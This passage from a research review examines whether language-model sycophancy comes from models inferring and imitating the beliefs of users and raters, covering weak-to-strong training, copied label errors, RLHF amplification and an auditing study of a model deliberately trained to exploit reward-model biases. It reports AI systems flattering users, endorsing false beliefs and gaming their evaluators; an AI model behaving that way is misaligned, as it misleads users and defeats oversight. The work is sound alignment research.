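It is less certain that the models attributed that opinion to the user. A paragraph about conservatives may make conservative phrases more likely in the text that follows, whether or not it describes the user. One could test this by attributing the same profile to a third person, much as *BASIL* does with opinions. The system prompt also told the models that they were writing for a user with this background, which a model could reasonably take as a request to tailor its comment. The scores are also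 rough, because the panel's ratings agreed only moderately with human ones (a correlation of 0.63 on 100 replies).

The same ambiguity affects subtler cues. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked pairs of questions that differed only in loaded vocabulary, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Answers shifted by an average of 0.74 points towards the side that favours the term, and open-weight models switched sides on 16.9% of the pairs, compared with 4.2% for closed models. A model might be guessing the politics of someone who writes "illegal immigrants", or it might only be continuing in the same vocabulary. The terms also carry different assumptions, so the two versions do not ask exactly the same question. *SyPS* (2026) looks at tone, and its results suggest that tests with a single neutral prompt may underestimate sycophancy, because real users express confidence, distress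 or a wish for validation.

### Conversation history and memory

People rarely tell an assistant their political background before asking for help. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected more natural material from 38 American students, who used a chatbot for their everyday queries for two weeks and averaged about 90 queries each. The researchers then gave several models these histories and two new tasks.

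In the first task, the model explained a policy that the US government could adopt on a topic such as immigration or taxes. Each participant rated how closely two explanations matched their own politics, one written with their history and one without it. The history made no significant difference on average, but it did when the model could work out the participant's politics. The researchers had asked each model to guess those politics from the history, and the participant had graded the guess. When the participant graded the guess "very accurate", the explanations were a quarter to half a point closer to their views on a four-point scale than when the model made no guess.

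This is some of the most direct evidence that models use beliefs they have inferred, since the effect would not depend on how accurately the model guessed if context alone caused it. The evidence is correlational and comes from two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini. Participants whose politics were easy to guess may also have stated political opinions in the history, which would have left the model less to infer.

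The second task gave a different result. Models gave advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Jain and colleagues counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. They compared replies given without context to replies that followed the participant's own history, a memory profile distilled from that history, or unrelated conversations of the same length. For three of the five models, the share of sycophantic replies changed by the following percentage points.

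| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | With unrelated conversations | With the user's history | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | No significant change |

Claude Sonnet 4 also became much more agreeable with a memory profile (+33 points), while GPT 5.1, the newest model in the study, did not change significantly with either kind of user context. How well a model understood the participant's personality made no significant difference to how much it agreed. In GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini, conversations unrelated to the user raised agreement about as much as the user's own conversations did, so much of the increase from conversation histories cannot come from what the model learned about the user. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the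 reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than what the profile contains. If a product becomes more flattering once it has a memory feature, that is a real problem for its users, but it is weak evidence that the model has worked out what they believe.

### Seeking the truth or seeking comfort

A user who asks "was I wrong?" may believe they were right, or may suspect they were wrong and want reassurance. A model that answers "no" could be matching the user's belief or offering reassurance. The difference matters because the human simulator answers according to what people believe to be true, while a comforting answer may not depend on the user's beliefs at all.

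Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models what they assumed about a user. In the open version, a model read a message and gave what it considered the three most likely descriptions of the writer. For three sets of messages about personal problems, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in these descriptions. For trivia questions, "seeking confirmation" was among the most common. In a structured version, the model scored nine assumptions from 0 to 1, including whether the user wanted emotional support, wanted objectivity, was right, or knew more about the situation than the model did.

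Different assumptions correlated with different kinds of sycophancy. Replies offered more emotional validation when the model assumed that the user wanted emotional support (a correlation of 0.62), and accepted the user's framing of the problem more often when the model assumed that the user was right (0.47). However, stating the assumptions could itself make the reply more sycophantic, so these correlations partly reflect the effect of having the model state them.

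To get around this, the researchers looked for the assumptions inside two Llama models. They trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict an assumption's score from a model's internal activity **h** while it reads a message. Each probe yields a direction **v** along which the predicted score rises. They then added a multiple of that direction while the model wrote its reply, without asking it to state any assumptions:

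**h**(steered) = **h** + α**v**

With a positive α for an assumption such as "seeking validation", replies offered more emotional validation, and with a negative α they offered less. For most probes, the correlation between α and the sycophancy score exceeded 0.89, but this measures how steadily the score rose, and the rise could still be small. Acceptance of the user's framing, for example, changed consistently but only slightly. Contrary to one prediction, steering towards "the user wants objectivity" made replies more evasive.

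The steering shows that these directions affect behaviour. It is harder to establish whether they represent assumptions about the user, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the directions may instead capture correlated features of the language or some unidentified common cause. Many of the probes also learned to predict one model's scores from another's activity. A probe that predicts Gemini's scores from Llama's activity must detect something in the message that leads Gemini to infer that the user wants emotional support, but Llama may not infer the same. It is somewhat reassuring that, for 61 of the 63 probes, the score was higher when the message included a sentence stating the matching assumption, such as "Assume the user is seeking emotional support", than when it included one denying it.

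Steering had weak and noisy effects on factual questions, which is the result most relevant to the human simulator. The strongest findings concern what the user wants to hear. Only one of the nine assumptions, "the user is right", concerns whether the user's beliefs are true, and even that is a poor proxy for modelling a false belief, because a model that tracked the user's beliefs would recognise the mistake and repeat it anyway, rather than accept it as true.

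One medical question illustrates the difference between missing a user's false belief and going along with it. In a dataset of prompts that take false beliefs about cancer for granted, a user asks how soon her husband can travel after his colostomy. Gemini gave her a score of 1.0 for being right and called the premise "completely reasonable". If it then answered without correcting her, the more likely reason would be that it missed the error. To detect a model that goes along with beliefs it infers users hold, an experimenter would need questions the model answers correctly on its own and profiles of people who would probably get them wrong.

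### Expectations learned in training

The assumption that people want comfort may be more a default than a judgment about the individual user. Cheng and colleagues showed people 50 questions from Reddit. Participants chose reassurance or empathy over information 68% of the time when judging what the asker wanted from other people, but only 54% of the time when they imagined putting the same question to an AI system. The models' scores for validation-seeking were high, averaging more than 0.72. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models have carried over the norms of conversation between humans from their training text.

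A default of this kind is closer to the human simulator than anything a model picks up from a biography, because a human simulator would have learned about people during training, and those people would be the raters. The biographies, histories and tone of voice were all in the prompt, and they gave the model information only about the user.

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) deliberately changed such expectations by training copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of invented documents about how people use AI, including news articles, research papers and forum threads. All four sets came from the same 1,625 scenarios and differed only in the main motive given for users: helping others, exploiting others, advancing their own legitimate goals, or just getting a task done. The researchers then gave each copy 300 requests for advice. Before replying, it scored four beliefs about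 the user: that they wanted validation, were right, knew more about the situation than the model, and wanted objectivity.

The copy trained on stories of exploitation was the least sycophantic, with the lowest scores for emotional validation, evasiveness and acceptance of the user's framing. Yet it was more inclined than the others to assume that users wanted validation instead of objectivity, which should have made it the most sycophantic, judging by the steering experiment. Its descriptions of users suggest why it wasn't. One user asked whether it would be wrong not to help her husband negotiate a discount on an engine part. The original model described someone who felt unappreciated and wanted balance, while the exploitation-trained copy described someone using the task "as a tool for emotional leverage". Language about manipulation, deception or advantage appeared in 36% of this copy's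 descriptions and in at most 8% of the others'. A model that assumes users want validation evidently does not flatter them if it also distrusts their reasons for wanting it.

The training changed more than beliefs about users. The same copy had the lowest ratings for alignment and the highest for traits such as narcissism and manipulativeness, so its lack of sycophancy may come partly from a generally hostile character. But Kumar and colleagues found that text about misaligned AI produced a different pattern, and that accounts of blameless misfortune did not make a model see users as manipulative. Gloomy training text alone therefore does not explain the results.

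Expectations from training could also outweigh evidence about the current user. In another test, the researchers placed five earlier requests from the same invented user before a request that could serve good or bad ends. Compared with a benign history, a history of exploitative requests made the other three trained copies 26 to 29 percentage points more likely to infer bad intent, but it did not change the exploitation-trained copy's judgment. Even without a history, that copy inferred bad intent in 78% of entirely benign requests, against at most 2% for the other models. The shift in belief appeared even when documents about exploitation made up only 1% of the training text. After that training, the model's answers agreed with the documents' account of users 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after training on ordinary web text alone.

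So a model can learn general beliefs about people in training and apply them to a user who gave it no reason to. A human simulator would also need to do this, but its beliefs would have to be about what its raters get wrong. These documents instead described what users want, and they stated the motive explicitly, in more than 12,000 texts. Raters cannot write down mistakes they do not know they are making, so a model would have to infer those mistakes from the labels.

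## Do strong models learn their supervisors' errors from training labels alone?

Strong models learn some of their supervisors' errors from labels alone, most readily when the errors follow a pattern that is easy to detect. In most experiments, the strong model still ends up more accurate than its supervisor. It is less clear whether a strong model can infer its supervisor's beliefs from labels and apply them to new kinds of questions, as a human simulator would have to.

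### How labels can carry a pattern of errors

Suppose a person labels 1,000 film reviews as positive or negative and takes every sarcastic review at face value, so "A triumph, I only fell asleep twice" is labelled "positive". A student model is trained on only the text and labels, with no information about who chose the labels and no opinion in the prompt. Training adjusts the student's weights to make each label more probable, so if the student answers "negative" to sarcastic reviews, training pushes it towards "positive" for texts with similar features. It may then mislabel new sarcastic reviews too, even if it reliably recognised sarcasm before training. Recognising sarcasm would even help it reproduce the labeller's errors, because it has to identify which reviews the labeller would get wrong.

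Whether a strong student model learns its supervisor's errors depends on how those errors are distributed. Suppose the supervisor mislabels 200 of 1,000 reviews at random. Every review then has an 80% chance of a correct label regardless of its content, and the student minimises its expected loss by giving the true answer a probability of 80%. If the student can do the task, the answer it rates most likely is always right. If the supervisor instead mislabels exactly the 200 sarcastic reviews, the student minimises its loss by getting all of those wrong too, so its accuracy is 80%, the same as its supervisor's.

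From the sarcastic reviews, the student might have learned either that sarcastic reviews count as positive or that the labeller reads everything literally. Both lead to the same answers on film reviews, but only the second resembles a human simulator, because it would also predict the labeller's mistakes about jokes and idioms. Although a human simulator must copy the labeller's errors, copied errors do not prove that a student is one.

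### Why agreement on the wrong labels matters

The usual measure of imitation is student-supervisor agreement, the share of test questions on which the two give the same answer. Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions that each have two possible answers. The supervisor is right on 800 and wrong on 200. Student A agrees with 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones:

- It agrees with 760 right answers and contradicts 40.
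- It agrees with 120 wrong answers and contradicts 80. With only two options, contradicting a wrong answer means being right.

Student A therefore answers 760 + 80 = 840 questions correctly (84%) and agrees with its supervisor on 760 + 120 = 880 (88%). The table compares it with two other students of the same supervisor.

| | Agreement where the supervisor is right | Agreement where it is wrong | Accuracy | Overall agreement |
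|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 95% | 60% | 84% | 88% |
| Student B | 90% | 40% | 84% | 80% |
| Student C | 100% | 40% | 92% | 88% |

Students A and B have the same accuracy and so the same PGR, but A shares 120 of its supervisor's errors and B shares 80. A and C agree with the supervisor equally often overall, though C is far more accurate. Only agreement on the supervisor's wrong labels shows how much of the supervisor's error each student reproduces.

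Overall agreement does give a lower limit on shared errors. A student that shared none could agree with this supervisor only on the 800 questions the supervisor got right, so 88% agreement implies at least 80 shared errors.

A strong model can make the same error as its supervisor without having learned it from the labels, because some questions mislead both. Training the same model on correct answers would show how often it makes the supervisor's mistakes anyway. If that model agreed with 35% of the wrong labels, the weak labels would account for 25 percentage points of Student A's 60% agreement.

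### Copied errors in the first weak-to-strong experiments

In the 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues, the agreement between students trained directly on weak labels and their supervisors was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy. This happened on the language tasks, in chess and in reward modelling, and at every model size. By the arithmetic above, these students must have shared some of their supervisors' errors.

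The course of training suggests that strong models learned at least some of their supervisors' errors from the labels. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had finished a single pass through the training data. Models usually overfit by memorising examples they see repeatedly, but these students had seen each example at most once, so they must have been learning something general about the weak labels, including their mistakes. Stopping training at the point of highest true accuracy raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but this isn't a usable method because finding that point requires correct labels.

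Larger students copied fewer errors, which surprised the researchers. A larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it gets, and training rewarded all of the students equally for imitation. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models may be hard for larger pretrained models to fit, at least with limited data. The result is less encouraging if, as they warn, human errors are easier to imitate.

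The confidence loss, the extra training term that raised PGR on the language tasks, directly discourages imitation. Suppose the weak label is "true" but the student gives "false" a probability of 90%. Ordinary training moves the student towards "true", while the extra term moves it towards its own answer. The extra term reduced the student's agreement with the supervisor, mainly on questions that the supervisor had got wrong. In a few settings, the student matched the truth more often than it matched the labels it had trained on. With the extra term, stopping training at the best moment added only about 5 points of PGR on the language tasks, compared with 15 without it.

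The term slightly harmed smaller students, and sometimes didn't help when student and supervisor were close in size. It also relies on the student's confident answers being true. If a model's most confident answers were predictions of what a person would say, the term would reinforce those predictions.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

Small models make only one kind of mistake, so Burns and colleagues also constructed supervisors whose errors were easier or harder to imitate. They took SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and recorded a mid-sized model's internal activity on each question as a long list of numbers. The supervisor was a linear probe that could use only the first part of the list. The student was a probe that could use all of it, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the rest. The supervisors learned from 10,000 questions with correct answers and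 then labelled another 13,000 for the students. The researchers compared three kinds of label:

1. With the supervisor's own labels, whose errors the student could simulate perfectly, students barely improved on their supervisors. They agreed with them far more often than the supervisors were right.
2. With correct labels flipped at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisor's, students became substantially more accurate than their labels.
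3. With labels from a supervisor that used 300 numbers, plus random errors on top, students ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the researchers added the noise.

In the third case, the students removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. Human labels contain both slips, which are random, and misconceptions, which are systematic. More labels would help a student average out the slips, but would only give it more examples of the misconceptions.

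A second set of tests used the language tasks. The researchers started with correct labels and flipped enough of them to match a weak model's error rate. They made five sets this way, flipping labels at random, on the longest questions, on the shortest, on those where a strong model trained on correct answers was least sure, and on those where it was most confidently right. A sixth set used the weak model's real labels for comparison. All six sets were equally accurate, but the students' results varied widely. With the weak model's real errors, students often improved at first and then began to learn the errors. When the errors fell on the longest questions, students learned them much faster. With random errors, accuracy often improved throughout training. A student can predict errors on long questions from length alone, whereas a small network's errors may not follow such a simple pattern.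 A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many errors its student will copy.

The most extreme test looks almost like a sycophancy test. The researchers added "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect" to every prompt, matching the weak label, and then asked "What do you think?", so the student could reproduce the supervisor's answer by repeating a word. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. Even with the confidence loss, it was only 0.046, compared with around 0.8 on the original tasks. The students had the same knowledge as before, but it hardly affected their answers.

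This is direct evidence that training can produce deference to stated beliefs if the labels always match them. It is weaker evidence that the model learned to simulate a human, because a model that only copied the belief stated in its context would score equally badly without predicting anyone's judgment. It also shows that weak labels can almost completely suppress a strong model's knowledge when imitation is easy enough.

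### Shared errors and complementary knowledge

Newer work separates errors that a student copies from those it would have made anyway. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how far two models agree beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models with accuracies *a* and *b* make unrelated errors on two-option questions, their expected agreement is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). For Student A and its supervisor, this is 0.84 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.704, so κ = (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704) ≈ 0.59. For Student B, which has the same accuracy, κ is only about 0.32. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities for each option and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

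The researchers paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each pair on 15 of the earlier language tasks with the confidence loss. The more a student's errors already resembled its supervisor's, the less it gained from training (a correlation of −0.85). Controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models weakens the correlation to −0.35, but it remains statistically significant. Students therefore seem to gain more from supervisors with different weaknesses, although the study does not establish that the difference causes the gain.

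Goel and colleagues also trained each student on correct answers to see what it was capable of. On the questions that this version answered correctly and the supervisor got wrong, students trained on weak labels were right 71.9% of the time and repeated the supervisor's error the other 28.1%. The second figure comes close to measuring copying, because it leaves out questions that were too hard for the student. But some of these errors would have happened anyway, since two training runs of the same model rarely agree on everything. The figure might also have been higher without the confidence loss.

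Supervisors got some questions right that students trained on correct answers got wrong. Students trained on weak labels answered 42.2% of these correctly, so they had apparently learned things from their supervisors that the correct answers had not taught them. When a label contradicts the student, either the supervisor or the student may be wrong. Copied errors are therefore partly a side effect of learning from a supervisor who sometimes knows better. A student that never deferred to the labels would avoid these errors, but it would also learn nothing new.

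The same study compared 130 models on two difficult benchmarks and found that models of similar ability made more similar mistakes as they became more capable. This is compatible with the finding that larger students copy fewer errors, which compares large models with small ones. But it complicates future measurements, because if supervisor and student tend to make the same mistakes independently, high agreement on wrong labels will be weak evidence of what the student learned from them. Such mistakes are also hard to catch because the two models agree.

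### People as weak supervisors

Only human errors matter for the human simulator. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, hired online workers to write answers to 1,000 general instructions, with one to two minutes for each, and trained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters on the results. Asked to explain a random forest, a machine-learning method, one worker described an unmapped forest in nature. The researchers later showed workers model-written alternatives, and the workers chose an accurate explanation of the method for this question.

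In each of two rounds, workers chose the model's answer over the human one with at least moderate confidence on more than 20% of questions, so the students sometimes surpassed the people who had trained them. But a mistake about random forests is close to a random error. Each worker wrote only 15 answers, so the training data mixed the habits of dozens of people, few of whom would have made that mistake. Learning an error that other workers contradict would do little to improve a student's fit to that data. A student would become a human simulator by learning the errors that most raters share. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure may not reproduce the errors people make on tasks beyond their ability.

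The same researchers ran larger experiments with small models as supervisors, on mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following. Students again outperformed their supervisors but fell well short of the same models trained on correct answers. The method for improving the training data separates memorising a supervisor's wrong answers from learning a pattern in its errors. A model tends to repeat mistakes in answers to prompts it trained on, so the researchers trained two models on different halves of the data and had each write answers for the other half. Only a learned pattern of errors can do damage on new questions.

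These experiments also included a stage in which the supervisor compared answers instead of writing them, as raters do in RLHF. The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely while penalising the model for moving far from where it started. When the comparisons were always correct, DPO improved students even after they had trained on flawed answers. When a small model made the comparisons, DPO brought little or no improvement and sometimes lowered accuracy. If the penalty was weak, students came to satisfy the faulty comparisons while their real performance fell. A strong penalty kept them too close to their starting point to correct what they had learned from the flawed answers.

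Using the same comparisons to replace bad training examples and then retraining from scratch worked better. The decline under a weak penalty is what one would expect if students learned the comparer's errors, but lower accuracy alone does not show that they made the same errors.

### A study of wrong answers that is easy to misread

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) cites *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) as evidence that models imitate human mistakes and can get worse when they train on erroneous human supervision. But although the training answers in that study came from educational and quiz websites, language models had extracted and rewritten them, so many of the errors may not be human. The researchers put the error rate above 50%, but GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers correct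 when it reviewed a set drawn from the same data.

They trained three models on 50,000 of these answers and compared the results with those from training on answers that GPT-4o had approved or written. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests.

| Model | Before training | Unchecked web answers | Answers approved by GPT-4o | Answers written by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 16.1 | 21.8 | 24.0 |
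| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 20.2 | 38.2 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 35.1 | 40.4 | 50.4 |

All three models got worse after training on unchecked answers and slightly better after training on approved ones, so bad answers can damage a capable model. But the study did not test whether the trained models repeated the mistakes in their training data. A model might also lose accuracy because it picks up a careless style of working, or because the training disrupts abilities it already had. Qwen2.5-7B scored slightly lower even after training on GPT-4o's own answers, which suggests that errors are not the only cause. When the models instead learned to write GPT-4o's critiques of the flawed answers, their averages rose to 27.5, 48.6 and 57.1. Flawed answers therefore do much less harm when models learn to criticise them than when models learn to imitate them, provided that a competent critic is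 available.

### Learning which labels to trust

If wrong labels hold students back, removing them should close most of the gap to training on correct answers. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activity whether each of its answers was right. They then trained the student only on the labels the network rated most likely to be right. The table shows the percentage of questions that the largest student in each of two model families answered correctly.

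| Task and student | Randomly chosen weak labels | Most trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Filtering closed nearly the whole gap on general knowledge, but only a small part of the gap in chess for the OLMo2 student. The filter also favoured easier puzzles, so the gains might have come from easier examples rather than fewer errors. To check, the researchers trained Qwen3 students on unfiltered labels for puzzles of matching difficulty. This helped the two smaller students but not the two larger ones, so cleaner labels are likely part of the explanation.

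On the general-knowledge tasks, the network learned to recognise errors from one benchmark with known answers and then worked well on others. The supervisor's internal activity therefore followed a recognisable pattern when it made mistakes. There is no such record of a human rater's internal activity, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work. The method also needs correct answers from a similar task, which may not exist in a field entirely beyond human ability.

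A student can also learn which of several supervisors to trust without any correct answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) first found that ordinary weak-to-strong training can fail badly on unfamiliar data. They had a supervisor trained on clear photographs label distorted ones. On 11 of 19 types of distortion, the student was less accurate than the supervisor.

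They then gave the student several supervisors and let training adjust how much weight each one received. The student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, although nothing in the data identified it. Labels alone can evidently carry information about how reliable their source is. But the student trains first on examples where all the supervisors agree, so it learns any error they all share. People who share a misconception would cause the same problem.

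### From copied errors to a model of the supervisor

A student that copies errors may have learned only a rule about its inputs. A human simulator would have to infer something that no training example states, such as what its raters believe. Models can make inferences of this general kind. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) trained models on examples that each contained a little indirect evidence. In one task, the examples gave only the distances between an unnamed city and known cities, and afterwards the model could say that the unnamed city was Paris. It did so without seeing the examples again or writing out any reasoning.

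The study included five such tasks, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. Models sometimes showed this ability even when they failed to draw the same conclusion from examples in the prompt. This matters for comparisons with sycophancy because a model that fails to infer a user's belief from a conversation might still learn the raters' beliefs during training.

A later paper, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), describes two related findings. Models can name the behaviour that their training examples display, even if no example describes it. They also absorb more from sources that the rest of the training data confirms than from sources it contradicts. The paper explains the second finding as an inference about reliability, in which the model adopts the hypothesis about a source that best fits the other data it has seen. A model that can infer that a source is unreliable might also infer how it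 errs. But this is probably harder than inferring a city's location from distances, which are all consistent with a single location. A group of raters has many beliefs, and their labels are mostly correct, so each error provides only a little evidence about the misconception behind it.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) comes closest to the other half of the problem, which is what a model does once it knows how its evaluator errs. The researchers deliberately trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models:

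1. They wrote documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as favouring recipes with chocolate in them, and continued the model's pretraining on these texts.
2. They trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, using demonstrations and reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model.
3. They tested it on the remaining five, which training had never rewarded it for exploiting, and on new errors that they introduced during testing.

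The model exploited these as well, which learning 47 separate habits would not explain. It seems to have learned a general aim, to produce whatever reward models rate highly, and to have filled in the details from what it had read. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released an open version of the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. According to their forum summary, it also generalised in a way that shows it had internalised the objective.

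This is stronger evidence for the human simulator than most sycophancy results, because the model applied its knowledge of an evaluator to cases where nobody had rewarded the error and no user had stated a preference. However, the model did not have to discover the errors or come up with this objective on its own, because the documents described the errors and discussed AI systems that pursue the objective. The evaluator was also a fictional reward model with odd preferences, whereas the raters in the vault example hold a false belief about the world.

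We still don't know whether a model that learns its supervisor's errors from labels alone will extend them to new kinds of errors. The students in the weak-to-strong experiments learned errors from labels, but they were tested on the same tasks they were trained on. Anthropic's model extended what it had learned to new errors, but it had read about those errors beforehand. Researchers could train a student on the literal-minded film reviewer's labels, with no idioms in the training data, and then ask it whether anybody was injured in a text that says a dinner cost an arm and a leg. A student that had learned only a rule about sarcastic reviews would say no, while one that had learned to read as literally as its supervisor would say yes, despite understanding the idiom.

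## Could raters have caught the errors behind today's sycophancy?

Raters could have caught most of the errors that sycophancy tests measure. The tests use questions with known answers, so a rater with a reference book, or with clear instructions to reward accuracy, could have marked the sycophantic reply down. Newer models also accept simple false claims much less often than older ones. The clearest evidence of raters missing errors they were trying to find comes from experiments in which no user states a belief. Even in those experiments, people with more time could probably have found the mistakes.

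### Lenient raters and fooled raters

Suppose a user writes that people use only a tenth of their brains, and a rater has to choose between a reply that agrees and one that corrects the claim. A lenient rater knows the claim is false but chooses the one that agrees, perhaps because it is friendlier. A fooled rater chooses it because they share the misconception or find the reply's argument convincing.

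Lenient raters and fooled raters reward the same reply, but the two cases have different implications for more capable models. Leniency can teach a model to say things its raters know to be false, but it can't teach the model to reproduce its raters' mistakes about the world, because lenient raters recognize the error. Weak-to-strong supervision is difficult because raters can be fooled.

An experiment could measure how often raters are lenient and how often they are fooled. In an invented example, raters see 100 pairs of replies, each with one false reply that agrees with the user and one accurate reply that doesn't, and they prefer the false reply in 40. The experimenter then asks which reply in each pair is accurate. The raters answer correctly for 30 of the 40, so they had been lenient in those cases, and telling them to reward accuracy should fix those errors. They were fooled in the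 other 10. If an internet search corrects eight of these, only two resemble the faked footage in the vault, where the viewer has nothing to look up.

### What raters and preference models chose

We can't make this separation with the preference data that Sharma and colleagues analysed in 2023. Their statistical model used 23 features and correctly predicted the rater's choice in 71.3% of comparisons it had not seen, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model (also called a reward model) trained on the same data. So the features captured much of what there was to learn from these choices.

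Agreement with the user was one of the strongest predictors of raters' preferences, but the analysis estimated its effect with all other features held equal, including truthfulness as GPT-4 judged it. A rater who picks the more agreeable of two equally truthful replies has not rewarded a falsehood. The result therefore shows that raters liked agreement, but not how often this led them to choose a wrong answer. The researchers also could not reliably separate the effect of matching users' stated views from that of matching their implied views, so they reported a combined effect.

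A second experiment offered a direct choice between truth and agreement. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, about half of them from a benchmark of common falsehoods and a podcast that debunks health fads, and the rest from GPT-4. They sorted these into eight levels of difficulty according to how likely Claude 2 thought each one was to be true. A user stated the misconception and asked for a comment, and there were three kinds of reply:

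- a short correction that gave no details
- a correction that also explained why the user was wrong
- a sycophantic reply that argued convincingly for the misconception

To make the sycophantic replies persuasive, the researchers prompted a model to agree with the user, sampled 4,096 replies and kept the one a preference model scored highest.

Claude 2's preference model favoured sycophantic replies over short corrections 95% of the time. The short corrections gave no reasons, so this comparison partly measures a preference for detailed replies. Corrections with an explanation usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions sycophantic replies beat them 45% of the time. The sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive, so these figures probably overstate how often ordinary ones would win.

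The researchers also showed each pair of replies, one sycophantic and one correcting the misconception with an explanation, to five crowd workers. The workers tended to choose the correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had no views of their own to defend, and their mistakes on the harder ones look more like being fooled than being lenient. But the researchers barred them from using the internet, where they could have checked many of these claims in a minute.

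Optimising against the preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. For the hardest misconceptions, the researchers sampled 4,096 replies from the model prompted to be sycophantic and selected the one the preference model scored highest. That reply was sycophantic about 75% of the time. With a judge that always preferred truthful replies, the figure would have been about 25%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, a truthful reply was available but the preference model scored a sycophantic one higher.

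The researchers also began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. The preference model then picked fewer sycophantic replies, though an ideal judge would still have done better. This improvement resembles leniency, because the model could evidently identify some of the accurate replies it had been marking down. The errors that remained are more likely to be cases where the model was fooled, and a preference model that treats a misconception as true is unlikely to reward a correction.

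### How a slight preference becomes a habit

If agreement changes the odds of winning a comparison by only a few points, it may seem surprising that trained models agree so often. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training magnifies such a preference. (Despite the shared surname, this is a different team from the one that ran the in-context updating experiments.)

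They treat RLHF as a reweighting of the replies that a model could already give. If a reply *y* has reward *r*(*y*), training changes its probability as follows:

new probability of *y* = old probability of *y* × e^(β*r*(*y*)) / *Z*

Here β is the optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly training pursues reward over staying close to the original model, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now let *A* be 1 if a reply agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The change in the model's rate of agreement is exactly

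change in agreement = Cov(*A*, e^(β*r*)) / *Z*

with the covariance taken over the original model's replies. Agreement therefore rises if agreeing replies are overrepresented among those with high reward. Under weak pressure the formula reduces to

change in agreement ≈ β × *p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

where *p* is how often the original model agreed.

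Suppose every agreeing reply scores 0.5 higher than every correction. Under Bradley-Terry, the standard model of comparisons, raters would then choose the agreeing reply 62% of the time. The table uses the exact formula to show the size of the effect in this invented case and two variations.

| Original model and reward | Agreement before | After weak pressure (β = 1) | After strong pressure (β = 4) |
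|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, agreeing scores 0.5 higher | 30% | 41% | 76% |
| Nearly always corrects, agreeing scores 0.5 higher | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Unsure, correcting scores 0.5 higher | 30% | 21% | 5% |

A preference of 62 to 38 can thus turn occasional agreement into the usual response, but it hardly affects a model that was almost certain to correct the user. Whether training makes the model agree more or less often depends only on which reply gets more reward.

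Raters can favour agreement in most comparisons and still produce a reward that favours correction. The reward gap between agreeing and corrective replies depends on the average log-odds of raters' choices, so a few near-unanimous rejections of sycophantic replies can outweigh a mild preference for agreement elsewhere. Suppose an agreeing reply wins 60% of the time in nine pairings out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth. It wins 54% of the time overall, but its average log-odds are slightly negative, so weak optimisation of this reward would reduce agreement.

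Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement, which match the two types of rater described above. Raters may like a supportive reply without sharing the user's belief, or they may hold the same misconception. The formula contains only the reward, so the amplification is the same in both cases, and we can't tell from a rise in sycophancy after RLHF which kind of rater caused it.

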